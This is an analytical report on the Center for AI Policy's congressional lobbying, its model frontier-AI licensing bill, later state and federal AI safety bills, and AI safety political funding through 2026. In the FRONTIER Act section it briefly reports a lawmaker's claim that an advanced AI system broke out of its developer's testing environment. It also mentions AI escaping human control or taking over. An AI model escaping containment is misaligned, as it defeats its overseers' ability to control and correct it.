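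The Center for AI Policy's (CAIP's) most unusual event was an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building on 24 February 2025. Teams from 14 universities let staffers try AI tools that designed new viruses, faked audio recordings and misrepresented drone deployments, according to CAIP's press release, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress*. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, toured the exhibits for half an hour. In the release, Green-Lowe hoped the event would lead to laws against "unreliable AI". That wording partly supports the fear of the grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund that CAIP was conflating unreliable AI with AI that might wipe people out. CAIP was blunter two months later, when it announced its model bill with a warning that the largest models would soon be more powerful than the people controlling them.

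CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen bills. Most of the eight that Kraus listed in CAIP's last newsletter were modest. They would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies, supported standards for outside assessments of AI, given researchers more computing power and required location checks on exported chips. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues developed the most ambitious bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, which would have created federal oversight of the most advanced models to reduce risks from weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. Green-Lowe complained that it did nothing about AI systems whose goals conflict with human values.

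Three of the sponsoring offices quoted CAIP in their press releases. CAIP was also the only listed endorser of a bill to spend $5 million on developing ways for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers. Green-Lowe thought it "pretty insane" that nobody else had endorsed the bill, because Congress may take silence from advocates as a sign that experts are not worried.

Three other offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills. Green-Lowe described the edits as strengthening a safety office, protecting safety officials' financial independence, and giving new powers to an agency that could use them well. He did not name the offices because doing so would break Washington norms. None of the three bills passed before that Congress ended in January 2025.

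By spring 2025 CAIP had moved on to the defence and spending bills, which Green-Lowe called essentially the only two that Congress must pass every year. Several offices had invited it to suggest AI safety measures for the bills, and it had submitted fifteen proposals.

### The model bill

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) wanted Congress to go much further than any of the bills CAIP endorsed. It published its own full draft bill, announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In April 2025 it revised the draft to rely more on private auditors and less on a federal bureaucracy, hoping to attract Republicans.

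The revised bill, the Responsible AI Act, exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Before releasing a general-purpose system, a developer above that threshold would hire independent auditors, who would have to certify that the system had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A new office, the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards. The developer could not deploy the system until the office issued a permit.

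Green-Lowe argued that compulsory audits would give outside evaluators bargaining power. Companies could choose whether to let evaluators in, so evaluators often got only a prototype or too little time. An auditor whose approval the company needed could insist on better access. The scheme would still depend on auditors being able to recognise a dangerous system, and Green-Lowe did not claim it would guarantee safety. He thought it would catch many of the flaws most likely to cause accidental disasters in the next few years.

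The bill also imposed joint and several liability for disasters. If a model's developer, the maker of a plug-in and a user together caused $2 billion of damage, and the plug-in maker had only $5 million, the victims could collect the whole sum from the developer. A developer therefore could not escape liability by handing risky work to a poor partner. The federal government could sue on the public's behalf over major security risks. Private groups could sue under this provision only if they had suffered at least $1 billion in tangible damage.

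Large data centres would have to meet security standards and know who their customers were. Wholesalers would have to report when they sold at least 100 specialised AI chips in a quarter, which would let the government locate the chips if it ever decided to halt development. Finally, officials could intervene at once if an AI system was causing a catastrophe or escaping human control. Green-Lowe admitted that these emergency powers would not help if AI took over very gradually or very fast.

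CAIP did not ask for a pause. Green-Lowe wrote that staffers responded to that idea with "blank stares" and soon ended the meeting, but responded to mandatory audits with invitations to come back and meet more senior people. He thought a global moratorium would protect people better if countries could enforce one, but saw nothing CAIP could do to bring it about.

He named no member of Congress who had agreed to introduce the model bill. In case the full bill did not succeed, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) invited congressional offices to take whichever parts they wanted and offered help adapting them.

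### What a meeting cost

CAIP had the equivalent of about six full-time staff on average over two years. At roughly $160,000 each, including overheads, they cost:

6 × $160,000 × 2 years = $1.92 million

Rounding that to $2 million gives a cost per meeting of:

$2,000,000 ÷ 406 ≈ $4,900

This figure is an upper bound, because the same money paid for everything else CAIP did, including the model bill, 14 research papers, 70 newsletters and 20 events. Employing two lobbyists for the full two years would have cost $640,000, or about $1,600 per meeting. That lower figure excludes the cost of the policy experts and organisers who, according to Green-Lowe, made the lobbyists credible.

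Neither figure measures whether the meetings were worthwhile. Dividing the same $2 million by the three accepted edits gives about $667,000 per edit. Green-Lowe reported no laws that CAIP helped to pass, so no cost per law can be calculated. A group could halve its cost per meeting by seeing twice as many junior aides who have no say over AI policy. Green-Lowe pointed out that even unwelcome groups can usually get a meeting or two with a low-level aide, because refusing would cause more offence.

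He gave more weight to the fact that legislative directors and committee lawyers met CAIP repeatedly and sometimes asked for its advice. This account would be more persuasive coming from those officials, but it is still better evidence than the total number of meetings. The accepted edits are the strongest evidence because an office had to change its own bill. Without the names, however, outsiders cannot check how much the changes mattered or whether another group had also suggested them.

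The claims about influence on individual politicians are weaker. CAIP endorsed Representative Tom Kean Jr., who later sent the heads of AI companies a letter asking about their voluntary security commitments. The letter echoed some language from CAIP's candidate questionnaire. Kean may have taken the idea from CAIP, or he may have filled in the questionnaire as he did because he already cared about the subject.

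Williams argued that endorsements help bills, citing research that bills with more endorsements attract more co-sponsors, though popular bills probably attract both endorsements and co-sponsors. When asked whether CAIP's work had made a difference, Williams said, "we don't really know". CAIP had been building relationships to use later, perhaps after an AI disaster, and it closed before it could find out whether they would work.

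### Five ways of reaching Congress

CAIP's closure affected some kinds of advocacy more than others. The table compares five kinds, some of which overlap because most groups used more than one.

| Channel | Main groups | Effect of tax law | Funders' preferences | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open calls for binding federal rules | CAIP, AI Policy Network, PauseAI US | Unfavourable | Mostly unfavourable | Continued, but much weaker |
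| Support for moderate bills | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Mixed; charities can do the research | Favourable | Continued |
| National-security arguments | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, AI Policy Network | Mixed | Fairly favourable | Continued |
| Constituent pressure | PauseAI US, Encode, CAIP's student network | Favourable to volunteers | Mixed | Continued and grew, without CAIP's planned event |
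| State legislation | Encode, Secure AI Project | Unfavourable | Fairly favourable | Continued and produced laws |

Open calls for binding federal rules had the least support. Charities faced limits on lobbying, Open Philanthropy set a high bar, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) did not give enough to keep CAIP going. The channel never closed completely, because the AI Policy Network (AIPN) continued to warn lawmakers about loss of control with money from individual donors. According to Williams, though, AIPN promoted politically viable proposals, while PauseAI US wanted an international treaty. Neither was an obvious replacement for CAIP, which had a detailed domestic licensing bill.

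CAIP had deliberately left to others most of the work on moderate bills, which would have funded voluntary safety standards or provided public computing power for researchers. Green-Lowe thought these bills would pass once Congress had time for them, and that CAIP could do little to speed them up. He considered Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, better placed to help. Open Philanthropy's support for ARI suited work on these bills.

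Funding kept these groups working, but they could not make Congress act. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025), a law firm's list of AI bills, showed only one as enacted by December: the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent. Moderate bills moved further the next year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to put the federal AI standards office into law. But as of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

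National-security arguments let groups discuss dangerous AI without first persuading an office that it might cause extinction. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund worked on tracking the location of advanced chips and strengthening the agency that enforces export controls. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who had testified to the House committee on competition with China, led AIPN's lobbying. SFF favoured at least some of this work, since it gave the Action Fund more than it gave any other lobbying group in 2024 and 2025. But a law to keep chips out of China does not necessarily make an American company's AI safer. Green-Lowe made the same complaint about export controls when he explained why CAIP wanted rules for domestic developers.

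Constituent pressure survived partly because volunteers cost little and, under the expenditure test, use up little of a group's lobbying allowance. PauseAI US had more than 15 local groups when Williams described it in September 2025 and has since reported over 50. Encode also mobilised the public, although it did a lot of other work. Green-Lowe found that congressional offices paid more attention to CAIP when it brought their constituents. But he expected a national movement to take years to build, because new volunteers need months to learn the subject before they recruit others. Funders who want results within one grant period may not wait that long.

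State legislation had the best results in 2025, though CAIP had thought it unpromising. Green-Lowe expected the federal government to override state laws or pressure governors, as California's congressional delegation had done over SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. He also thought states were outmatched. Meta spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, while the civil division of California's justice department had a budget of $20 million.

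Advocates tried again with a milder bill, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traced the bill to SB 1047 and to the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. Encode had co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. According to *The new frontier*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, California and New York were the first states to pass laws making developers of the most advanced models more transparent and accountable for catastrophic risks. The law firm Alston & Bird noted that New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act that December, eight days after President Trump issued an order to challenge burdensome state AI laws.

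The Secure AI Project had also worked closely on the New York bill. Like Encode, it received money from SFF in 2025, so funders helped keep this channel open. They did so even though lobbying a state legislature counts against a charity's lobbying limit, just as lobbying Congress does. Williams decided to donate to the Secure AI Project after CAIP closed.

These successes involved compromise. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A funder could reasonably conclude that moderate advocacy works better. A supporter of CAIP could answer that a modest law is easier to pass when someone else is asking for a strict one, but the state record alone is not enough to tell whether SB 1047 made SB 53 easier to pass.

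Politics in Washington also held back calls for binding federal rules and made CAIP's model bill unlikely to pass soon. But CAIP still had access to Congress when lack of money ended its talks there. In spring 2025, several months after the change of government, congressional offices were inviting its proposals for the defence and spending bills.

### What stopped with CAIP

CAIP's relationships with congressional staff were probably the hardest thing to replace. Its lobbyists may have kept their contacts when they moved to other jobs, but nobody was paying them to visit the same offices every quarter about catastrophic AI risk. Congressional staff change jobs too, so a successor group would have to build many of those relationships anew.

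In May, CAIP was still following up with offices to get the fifteen proposals into the final bills. After the layoffs, it could have answered an office's questions but could no longer lobby properly for all fifteen. Some may have gone ahead without CAIP, but Green-Lowe did not publish their text or name the offices considering them, so it is very hard to find out whether any became law.

CAIP had also planned a national day of action for autumn 2025, when it hoped to bring hundreds of volunteers to Washington and train them to argue for the model bill. It had expanded its student network from 14 colleges to 25 after the February exhibition, and was recruiting through associations of teachers, social workers, psychologists and firefighters. After the layoffs it no longer had the staff to organise an event of that size.

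CAIP's less distinctive plans were to lobby for a bill protecting whistleblowers at AI companies and to revive several measures that the Senate Commerce Committee had approved in 2024. Other groups could take these up more easily because both already had supporters in Congress. The model bill and its cost estimate remained public, and Williams compiled internal documents for anyone who wanted to start a successor.

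### Whether anyone else was drafting strong federal legislation

In September 2025 Williams wrote that no advocacy organisation was focused on developing and promoting AI safety laws strong enough to meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction. Later that month, legislators showed that they could write such bills without CAIP when Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal testing programme. In May, Green-Lowe had complained that the two senators had never turned their one-page framework from 2023 into a bill.

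In 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a bill closer to CAIP's model, the FRONTIER Act. Seven weeks earlier, in June, they had published a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have blocked some state laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act was narrower but had stronger powers. In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe had complained of good policies with "no champions in the political arena", but the bill's proposal for independent audits now had six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

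The summary below draws on CAIP's descriptions of its model and on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| | CAIP's model bill, 2025 | FRONTIER Act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that spend at least $1 billion on training a general-purpose system | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; larger companies have more duties |
| Independent checks | Auditors must certify safeguards before deployment | Yearly compliance audits for large developers; continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for the largest |
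| Power to stop a model | Government can refuse a permit | Commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Penalties and liability | Shared liability and new rights to sue | Fines of up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order |
| Chips and data centres | Security rules, customer checks and reports of chip sales | No equivalent in the summary |

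CAIP's bill and the FRONTIER Act differ most in who bears the burden of proof. Under CAIP's bill, a company would have to show that its system was safe enough before deploying it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company could deploy the system unless the government found an imminent risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident causing at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. An emergency order would expire after 45 days if provisional or 90 days if final, and the government would have to justify it if the company asked for a hearing. When a new model's danger was unknown, CAIP's bill would therefore tend to delay its release, while the FRONTIER Act would usually allow it.

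The FRONTIER Act is stronger in one respect, because its emergency powers explicitly cover models that a company uses only internally, while CAIP's permit applied to deployment. CAIP's emergency powers might have covered some of those cases, but a developer could presumably have finished training a dangerous model before it needed a permit.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Its sponsors named the California and New York laws, and a similar one in Illinois, as targets. Green-Lowe's fear that Congress would override state laws was therefore justified, though the bill would replace them with federal duties that are in some ways tougher.

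*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, credits commenters with improving the draft bill. It notes that the final version closed a loophole for companies with a lot of capital but no revenue, and cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also criticizes the bill for providing no money for the new office, letting the commerce secretary appoint its head without a fixed term, and dropping the earlier draft's protections for whistleblowers. CAIP's accepted edits in 2024 had dealt with similar problems, such as the financial independence of safety officials. The Canary Institute was preparing its own suggestions for the sponsors, so some of this work continued after CAIP closed.

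There is no sign that the sponsors borrowed from CAIP's model, and independent audits were a common idea by then. Events probably did more to build support. One sponsor, quoted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. This was close to the "warning shot" that CAIP had wanted to prepare for, and came about a year after CAIP had let its lobbyists go. But Trahan and Obernolte had published their first draft seven weeks before the bill was introduced, so the incident cannot explain why they began.

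Other members also became more willing to support binding rules. Representative Ted Lieu, who in 2024 had doubted that Congress needed to crack down on the most advanced systems, introduced a bipartisan bill to let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). In August, one of that bill's sponsors was seeking to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By September, senators from both parties were close to introducing their own safety bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026).

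The surviving advocacy groups had also changed their message. In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute and others asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, and warned openly of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks" (ARI, 2026). A year earlier, CAIP had left the moderate bills to ARI. The letter lists what a law should contain but includes no draft, so it fills only part of the gap that Williams described.

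Williams was therefore probably right about advocacy groups in September 2025, but wrong if the claim meant that strong federal proposals would disappear without one. By late 2026, votes were in shorter supply than ideas. On 19 November, three more House members released an outline for sweeping bipartisan legislation (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An experienced drafting team could have helped them turn the outline into a bill.

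## Campaign-finance filings and later grants: whether dependence on a few donors eased

Defending Our Values PAC, a political committee backed by AI safety donors, spent nearly $1 million in the 2026 elections supporting Celeste Maloy of Utah, one of the three House members behind that outline. That was almost twice what the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) raised in its last full year. Campaign-finance records show that AI safety politics had much more money by then, but not whether the spending influenced her.

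Defending Our Values is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It belongs to a network that two former members of Congress built in late 2025 around a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action. One of them, Brad Carson, also co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The other, Chris Stewart, represented Utah as a Republican. The network's other two super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats, and Public First, which raises money and passes it to the other two.

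Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June 2026, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). When CAIP closed, all direct advocacy on AI safety probably received $10 million to $20 million a year. Much of Public First Action's money was for elections, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

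### Which donors the public can see

Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but a 501(c)(4) does not have to make its donors public. If an engineer gives $500,000 to Public First, a super PAC, the filing lists the engineer's name, employer and gift. If the engineer instead gives the money to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), and it passes the money to Public First, the filing lists only Public First Action. Routing money this way is legal and fairly common in Washington.

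Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* compiles the filings, with separate entries for Jobs and Democracy PAC and Defending Our Values PAC. Those two super PACs and Public First together reported raising $34.06 million by 30 September 2026. The total is $29.71 million after subtracting $4.35 million that was counted twice, because Public First raised it and then gave it to the other two.

| Source of the three super PACs' money | Amount | Share |
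|---|---|---|
| Public First Action, which does not name its donors | $24.34 million | 82% |
| Anthropic employees | $3.36 million | 11% |
| Employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI | $0.36 million | 1% |
| Other named individuals | $0.59 million | 2% |
| Remainder, mostly absent from the tracker's lists of top donors | $1.06 million | 4% |

The public can therefore trace only about 15 percent of the money to named people. Six Anthropic employees gave 78 percent of that portion. Peter Lofgren, a member of the technical staff, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, each gave about $1 million, and Jan Leike, who leads alignment work, gave $600,000. Lofgren's gifts would have covered more than seven months of CAIP's minimum budget.

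These people may not be typical of the hidden donors, since anyone who wanted privacy could give through the 501(c)(4). Carson told reporters that Public First Action had received money from employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). He gave no amounts, so AI company employees could have given most of the hidden money or only a little.

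Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* pointed out that Public First Action campaigns for openness at AI companies while hiding most of its own donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave Public First $500,000 under his own name, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He is probably right, but a voter who sees one of the network's advertisements still cannot find out who paid for most of it.

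### What Anthropic's gift could pay for

Anthropic is the only publicly known donor to Public First Action, and it is known because it announced its gift. When Anthropic (2026) gave the first $20 million in February, it said the money would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the gift in its headline as money for candidates, which was wrong or at least misleading. In July Anthropic (2026) gave another $20 million and said Public First Action could not use either donation to influence a federal, state or local election.

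If Public First Action kept to that condition, the $24.34 million it sent to its super PACs came from other donors. They had given enough to cover it, since Anthropic had supplied only $20 million of the $80 million raised by June. Anthropic is the largest known donor, but the company's own share was probably below 40 percent after the July gift brought the total to more than $100 million. Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in an independent tracker of political money, nevertheless describes the network as funded chiefly by Anthropic.

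The condition restricts the group less than it seems to. If Anthropic's money pays for staff, polling and research, Public First Action can spend more of its other gifts on elections. Spending $40 million on education and policy would also make it easier for the group to stay within the limit on campaigning by a 501(c)(4). Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) notes that the group may run issue advertisements, which discuss a political topic without asking people to vote for anyone. An advertisement for AI safety laws that runs a month before an election could help a candidate who supports them, even if it doesn't name that candidate.

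Anthropic's stated aims moved closer to CAIP's between the two gifts. In February it wanted transparency from developers, export controls on chips, and narrow rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July it said transparency was no longer enough and governments should be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. CAIP's model bill would have let the government do that by refusing a permit.

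### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Public First Action's founders set it up to counter Leading the Future, a super PAC network that supports light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. In April 2026 Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* found only $80.8 million in the super PACs' filings. The difference probably includes money held by Build American AI, an affiliated 501(c)(4) that does not disclose its donors, and may also include pledges. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later withdrew a planned gift of $25 million.

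Leading the Future relies on even fewer people than the AI safety groups do. Its main super PAC had raised $75.54 million by the end of March, according to Transformer, and $75 million of that came from Brockman, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. But its super PACs get nearly all their money from named donors, so the public knows much more about who paid for its campaigning than about who paid for Public First's.

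The AI safety side caught up during the autumn. By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors, including those outside the Public First network, had spent $48 million on the elections, according to Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*. Guardrails Alliance, a newer group that technology workers support, had raised $11.7 million between its super PAC and its 501(c)(4). Leading the Future reported no new donations for the third quarter, while another new safety PAC, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tally reported after the vote by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

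More than half of the Public First network's election spending went to one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. Transformer's tracker lists $15.03 million and Citation Needed's lists $13.2 million. The higher sum would have covered CAIP's minimum budget for more than nine years. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, and he lost the Democratic primary in June.

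The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since called for aggressive federal regulation. So even if Bores had won, the money would probably have made only a modest difference to how that seat votes on AI. It may have helped elsewhere by showing other candidates that they would have allies if Leading the Future attacked them.

After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close contests. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Tomorrow Together won all six races it entered, but in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that it is unclear how strongly AI affected the congressional results.

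### Elections or work with congressional offices

All the money that outsiders can trace through the super PACs was for elections, but this reflects the disclosure rules as much as donors' choices. The FEC tracks election money and does not collect records of what a 501(c)(4) spends on meetings with congressional staff, so anyone who relies on its data will tend to underestimate lobbying.

Public First Action's own totals give a rough idea of what is missing:

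$80 million by June + $20 million from Anthropic in July = $100 million

$24.34 million ÷ $100 million ≈ 24%

At most about a quarter of what Public First Action raised had gone to its three super PACs by the end of September. Hashim and Irwin reported in October that the network had also given $3 million to an outside super PAC backing Scott Wiener, a California legislator with a long record on AI safety. The rest may have paid for lobbying, public education or issue advertisements, or the group may not have spent it yet. Reuters reported that the group lobbies US officials but gave no figure.

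Two other kinds of record could narrow this down, though neither will publicly identify the group's donors. Organisations that employ lobbyists report their federal lobbying costs to Congress every quarter. The group's annual tax return will give totals for lobbying and political spending and list large grants to other organisations, including any to the Washington groups that survived 2025. If the group uses the calendar year, its return for 2026 is not due until May 2027.

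Even a large lobbying budget might not replace CAIP's regular contact with congressional offices, which requires steady funding in years without elections. Some of the new donors were instead responding to the industry's political spending. Cohen wanted to counteract it, and Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that Leading the Future's early fundraising had prompted him to give. If Leading the Future shrinks, donors like them may see less need to keep giving, even though members of Congress will still be writing AI bills.

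### Coefficient Giving since its renaming

Coefficient Giving, which had turned CAIP down when it was called Open Philanthropy, directed over $1 billion in 2025. That was an increase of more than 50 percent, according to Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna eased a little, as donors other than their foundation, Good Ventures, supplied about 20 percent of the money, up from about 15 percent in 2024. These figures cover all of Coefficient Giving's causes, so the share in AI could be quite different.

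Coefficient Giving's best-known AI safety grant from this period was about $36.6 million, given in November 2025 to Redwood Research, which researches how to keep AI systems under control. That would have covered CAIP's minimum budget for almost 23 years. In 2026 Coefficient Giving also opened *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. The founders of a successor to CAIP could presumably apply, though they would still have to meet the funder's standard for advocacy.

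There is little public evidence that this standard changed. ARI still lists Coefficient Giving as a supporter, but this shows only that the funder kept backing the kind of 501(c)(4) it already liked. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, did not discuss 501(c)(4) groups in a long interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

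A 2026 forum post, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, argues that 501(c)(4) groups are still much shorter of money than research charities. It cites the Redwood grant and more than $30 million for FAR.AI, another research group. Those grants show that research money was plentiful, but Public First Action's $80 million shows that donors would also fund a 501(c)(4) with well-known leaders and an election to fight. The post's argument is more convincing for smaller groups that mainly lobby.

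### Why new giving depends on stock-market listings

Much of the money that AI safety groups hope for is still in the form of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Employees and founders of a private company can usually sell only when the company or an investor arranges it. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, they can sell to anyone after an initial waiting period, and give away the proceeds. Smith reported in September that both companies planned to list in late 2026. He cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the listings would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, the sum would be:

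$370 billion × 10% = $37 billion a year

Berger rounded this to about $40 billion and said Coefficient Giving had basically no idea how much it would receive, because the donors are individuals who will decide for themselves. Most of the money will go to causes other than AI. But even a thousandth of it, $37 million a year, would probably be more than all direct advocacy on AI safety was receiving when CAIP closed.

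The estimate depends on share prices. If the two companies were worth half as much, the yearly sum would fall to about $18.5 billion, and a group that had hired staff expecting the higher figure could face a shortfall like CAIP's. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. This is especially awkward for advocates of strict rules, because a law that delayed new models could lower the value of the shares that fund their work.

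Donors also cannot easily redirect shares to lobbying once they have promised them to charities or put them in donor-advised funds, so a listing could make research charities much richer without doing the same for groups like CAIP.

### More donors, but similar fortunes

A group that wants to influence AI policy now has more potential donors than CAIP had in 2025. Some of the new donors have no obvious financial tie to an AI developer. Cohen works at a university, and Eliosoff's fund invests in cryptocurrency, though he is also active in effective altruism.

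Employees of AI companies gave about 86 percent of what named individuals contributed to the Public First super PACs. Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in Anthropic too, but they made their first fortunes elsewhere. Many of the new donors depend on an AI company for both their salary and their savings.

Public First Action accepted $40 million from Anthropic, a donation that the donor rules at CAIP and Carson's own ARI would have forbidden. Analysts disagree about how to classify this money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) includes Anthropic among the AI companies and executives that gave over $180 million to influence the elections, while Curi counts donations from AI company researchers as part of a movement for safety.

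Employees sometimes disagree with their employers. Brockman withdrew his second gift to Leading the Future partly because OpenAI staff objected. An engineer with OpenAI shares may want Congress to restrain the company, and may understand the reasons better than most people. But a fall in AI share prices would hurt many of these donors at once, whatever their opinions, so having more of them protects advocacy groups less than one would expect from their number.

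The largest uncertainty is who gave the $24.34 million that reached the super PACs through Public First Action. The network depends heavily on the industry it wants to regulate if the donors were mostly AI company employees, but it has a broader base than any of the Washington groups had in 2025 if they were mostly people from other fields. Public First Action told Transformer that it does not comment on its largest donors.

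## Press coverage and official statements on whether the groups were independent

Suspicion about who pays for AI safety advocacy predates Public First Action. Politico reported on Open Philanthropy's network in October 2023, when the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was four months old, and opponents have since called the whole field a front for a few billionaires or for Anthropic. People who repeat the charge often fail to distinguish between what members of Congress wrote, what their aides asked in meetings, what journalists reported and what opponents alleged. Most of the members' written complaints are about other issues, such as peer review, foreign governments or data centres.

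### What members of Congress put in writing

Members of Congress came closest to complaining about AI safety donors on 14 December 2023, when six members of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up the US AI Safety Institute. NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency planned research grants to two outside groups, apparently without a competition. They did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The members wrote that outside groups working on AI safety "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

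Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one of the two groups as RAND, a large think tank that had received over $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity. The letter named neither group, although a footnote cited a RAND report as an example of research without academic peer review. A spokesperson for the committee's chairman would not confirm or deny that RAND was involved. The members' stated complaint was about competition and scientific quality. The claim that members and aides were worried about RAND's connection to Open Philanthropy comes from two unnamed people who spoke to Politico, one of whom worked on AI policy at a major tech company that may have had its own reasons to play down catastrophic risk.

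Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a different complaint in a letter to the attorney general on 21 November 2024, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He argued that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research nonprofit, should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which covers people who do political work in the United States for a foreign principal. He pointed out that GovAI's leaders lived in Britain, that its American branch had only a "virtual office", and that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington. In the accompanying press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), he warned against copying European rules.

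The letter does not mention GovAI's philanthropic donors. It also calls GovAI a "principal of a foreign agent", but the law it quotes requires the agent to register, so Cruz would have needed to show whose agent GovAI was.

A hostile legislator could have made a similar argument against some of the Washington groups. The FARA passage that Cruz quoted covers organisations that a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". Jaan Tallinn is Estonian, and more than half of CAIP's income in the year to May 2025 came through his Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). That alone would not have made CAIP a foreign agent, because the law also requires that a group do political work for the foreign principal or in its interests. The argument would not have applied to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which refuses money from outside the United States.

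After becoming the committee's chairman in 2025, Cruz opened an inquiry into the Future of Privacy Forum. His press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called it a "woke AI nonprofit" and accused it of using federal grants to promote left-wing state laws. The forum works mainly on privacy and discrimination, and the inquiry concerned public money. The inquiry shows that Cruz was willing to investigate the funding of a nonprofit whose policies he disliked, and other groups may have noticed.

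In June and July 2026, ten Republican members of Congress signed three letters about foreign money in AI debates. Representative Brett Guthrie and two colleagues wrote on 4 June, and The Washington Times (2026) quoted Guthrie as saying that Americans "deserve to know who is bankrolling" opposition to data centres. On 10 June, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of nonprofits that he said China was financing (Cotton, 2026). Representative Lance Gooden and five others asked for a similar investigation on 21 July (Rep. Gooden's office, 2026).

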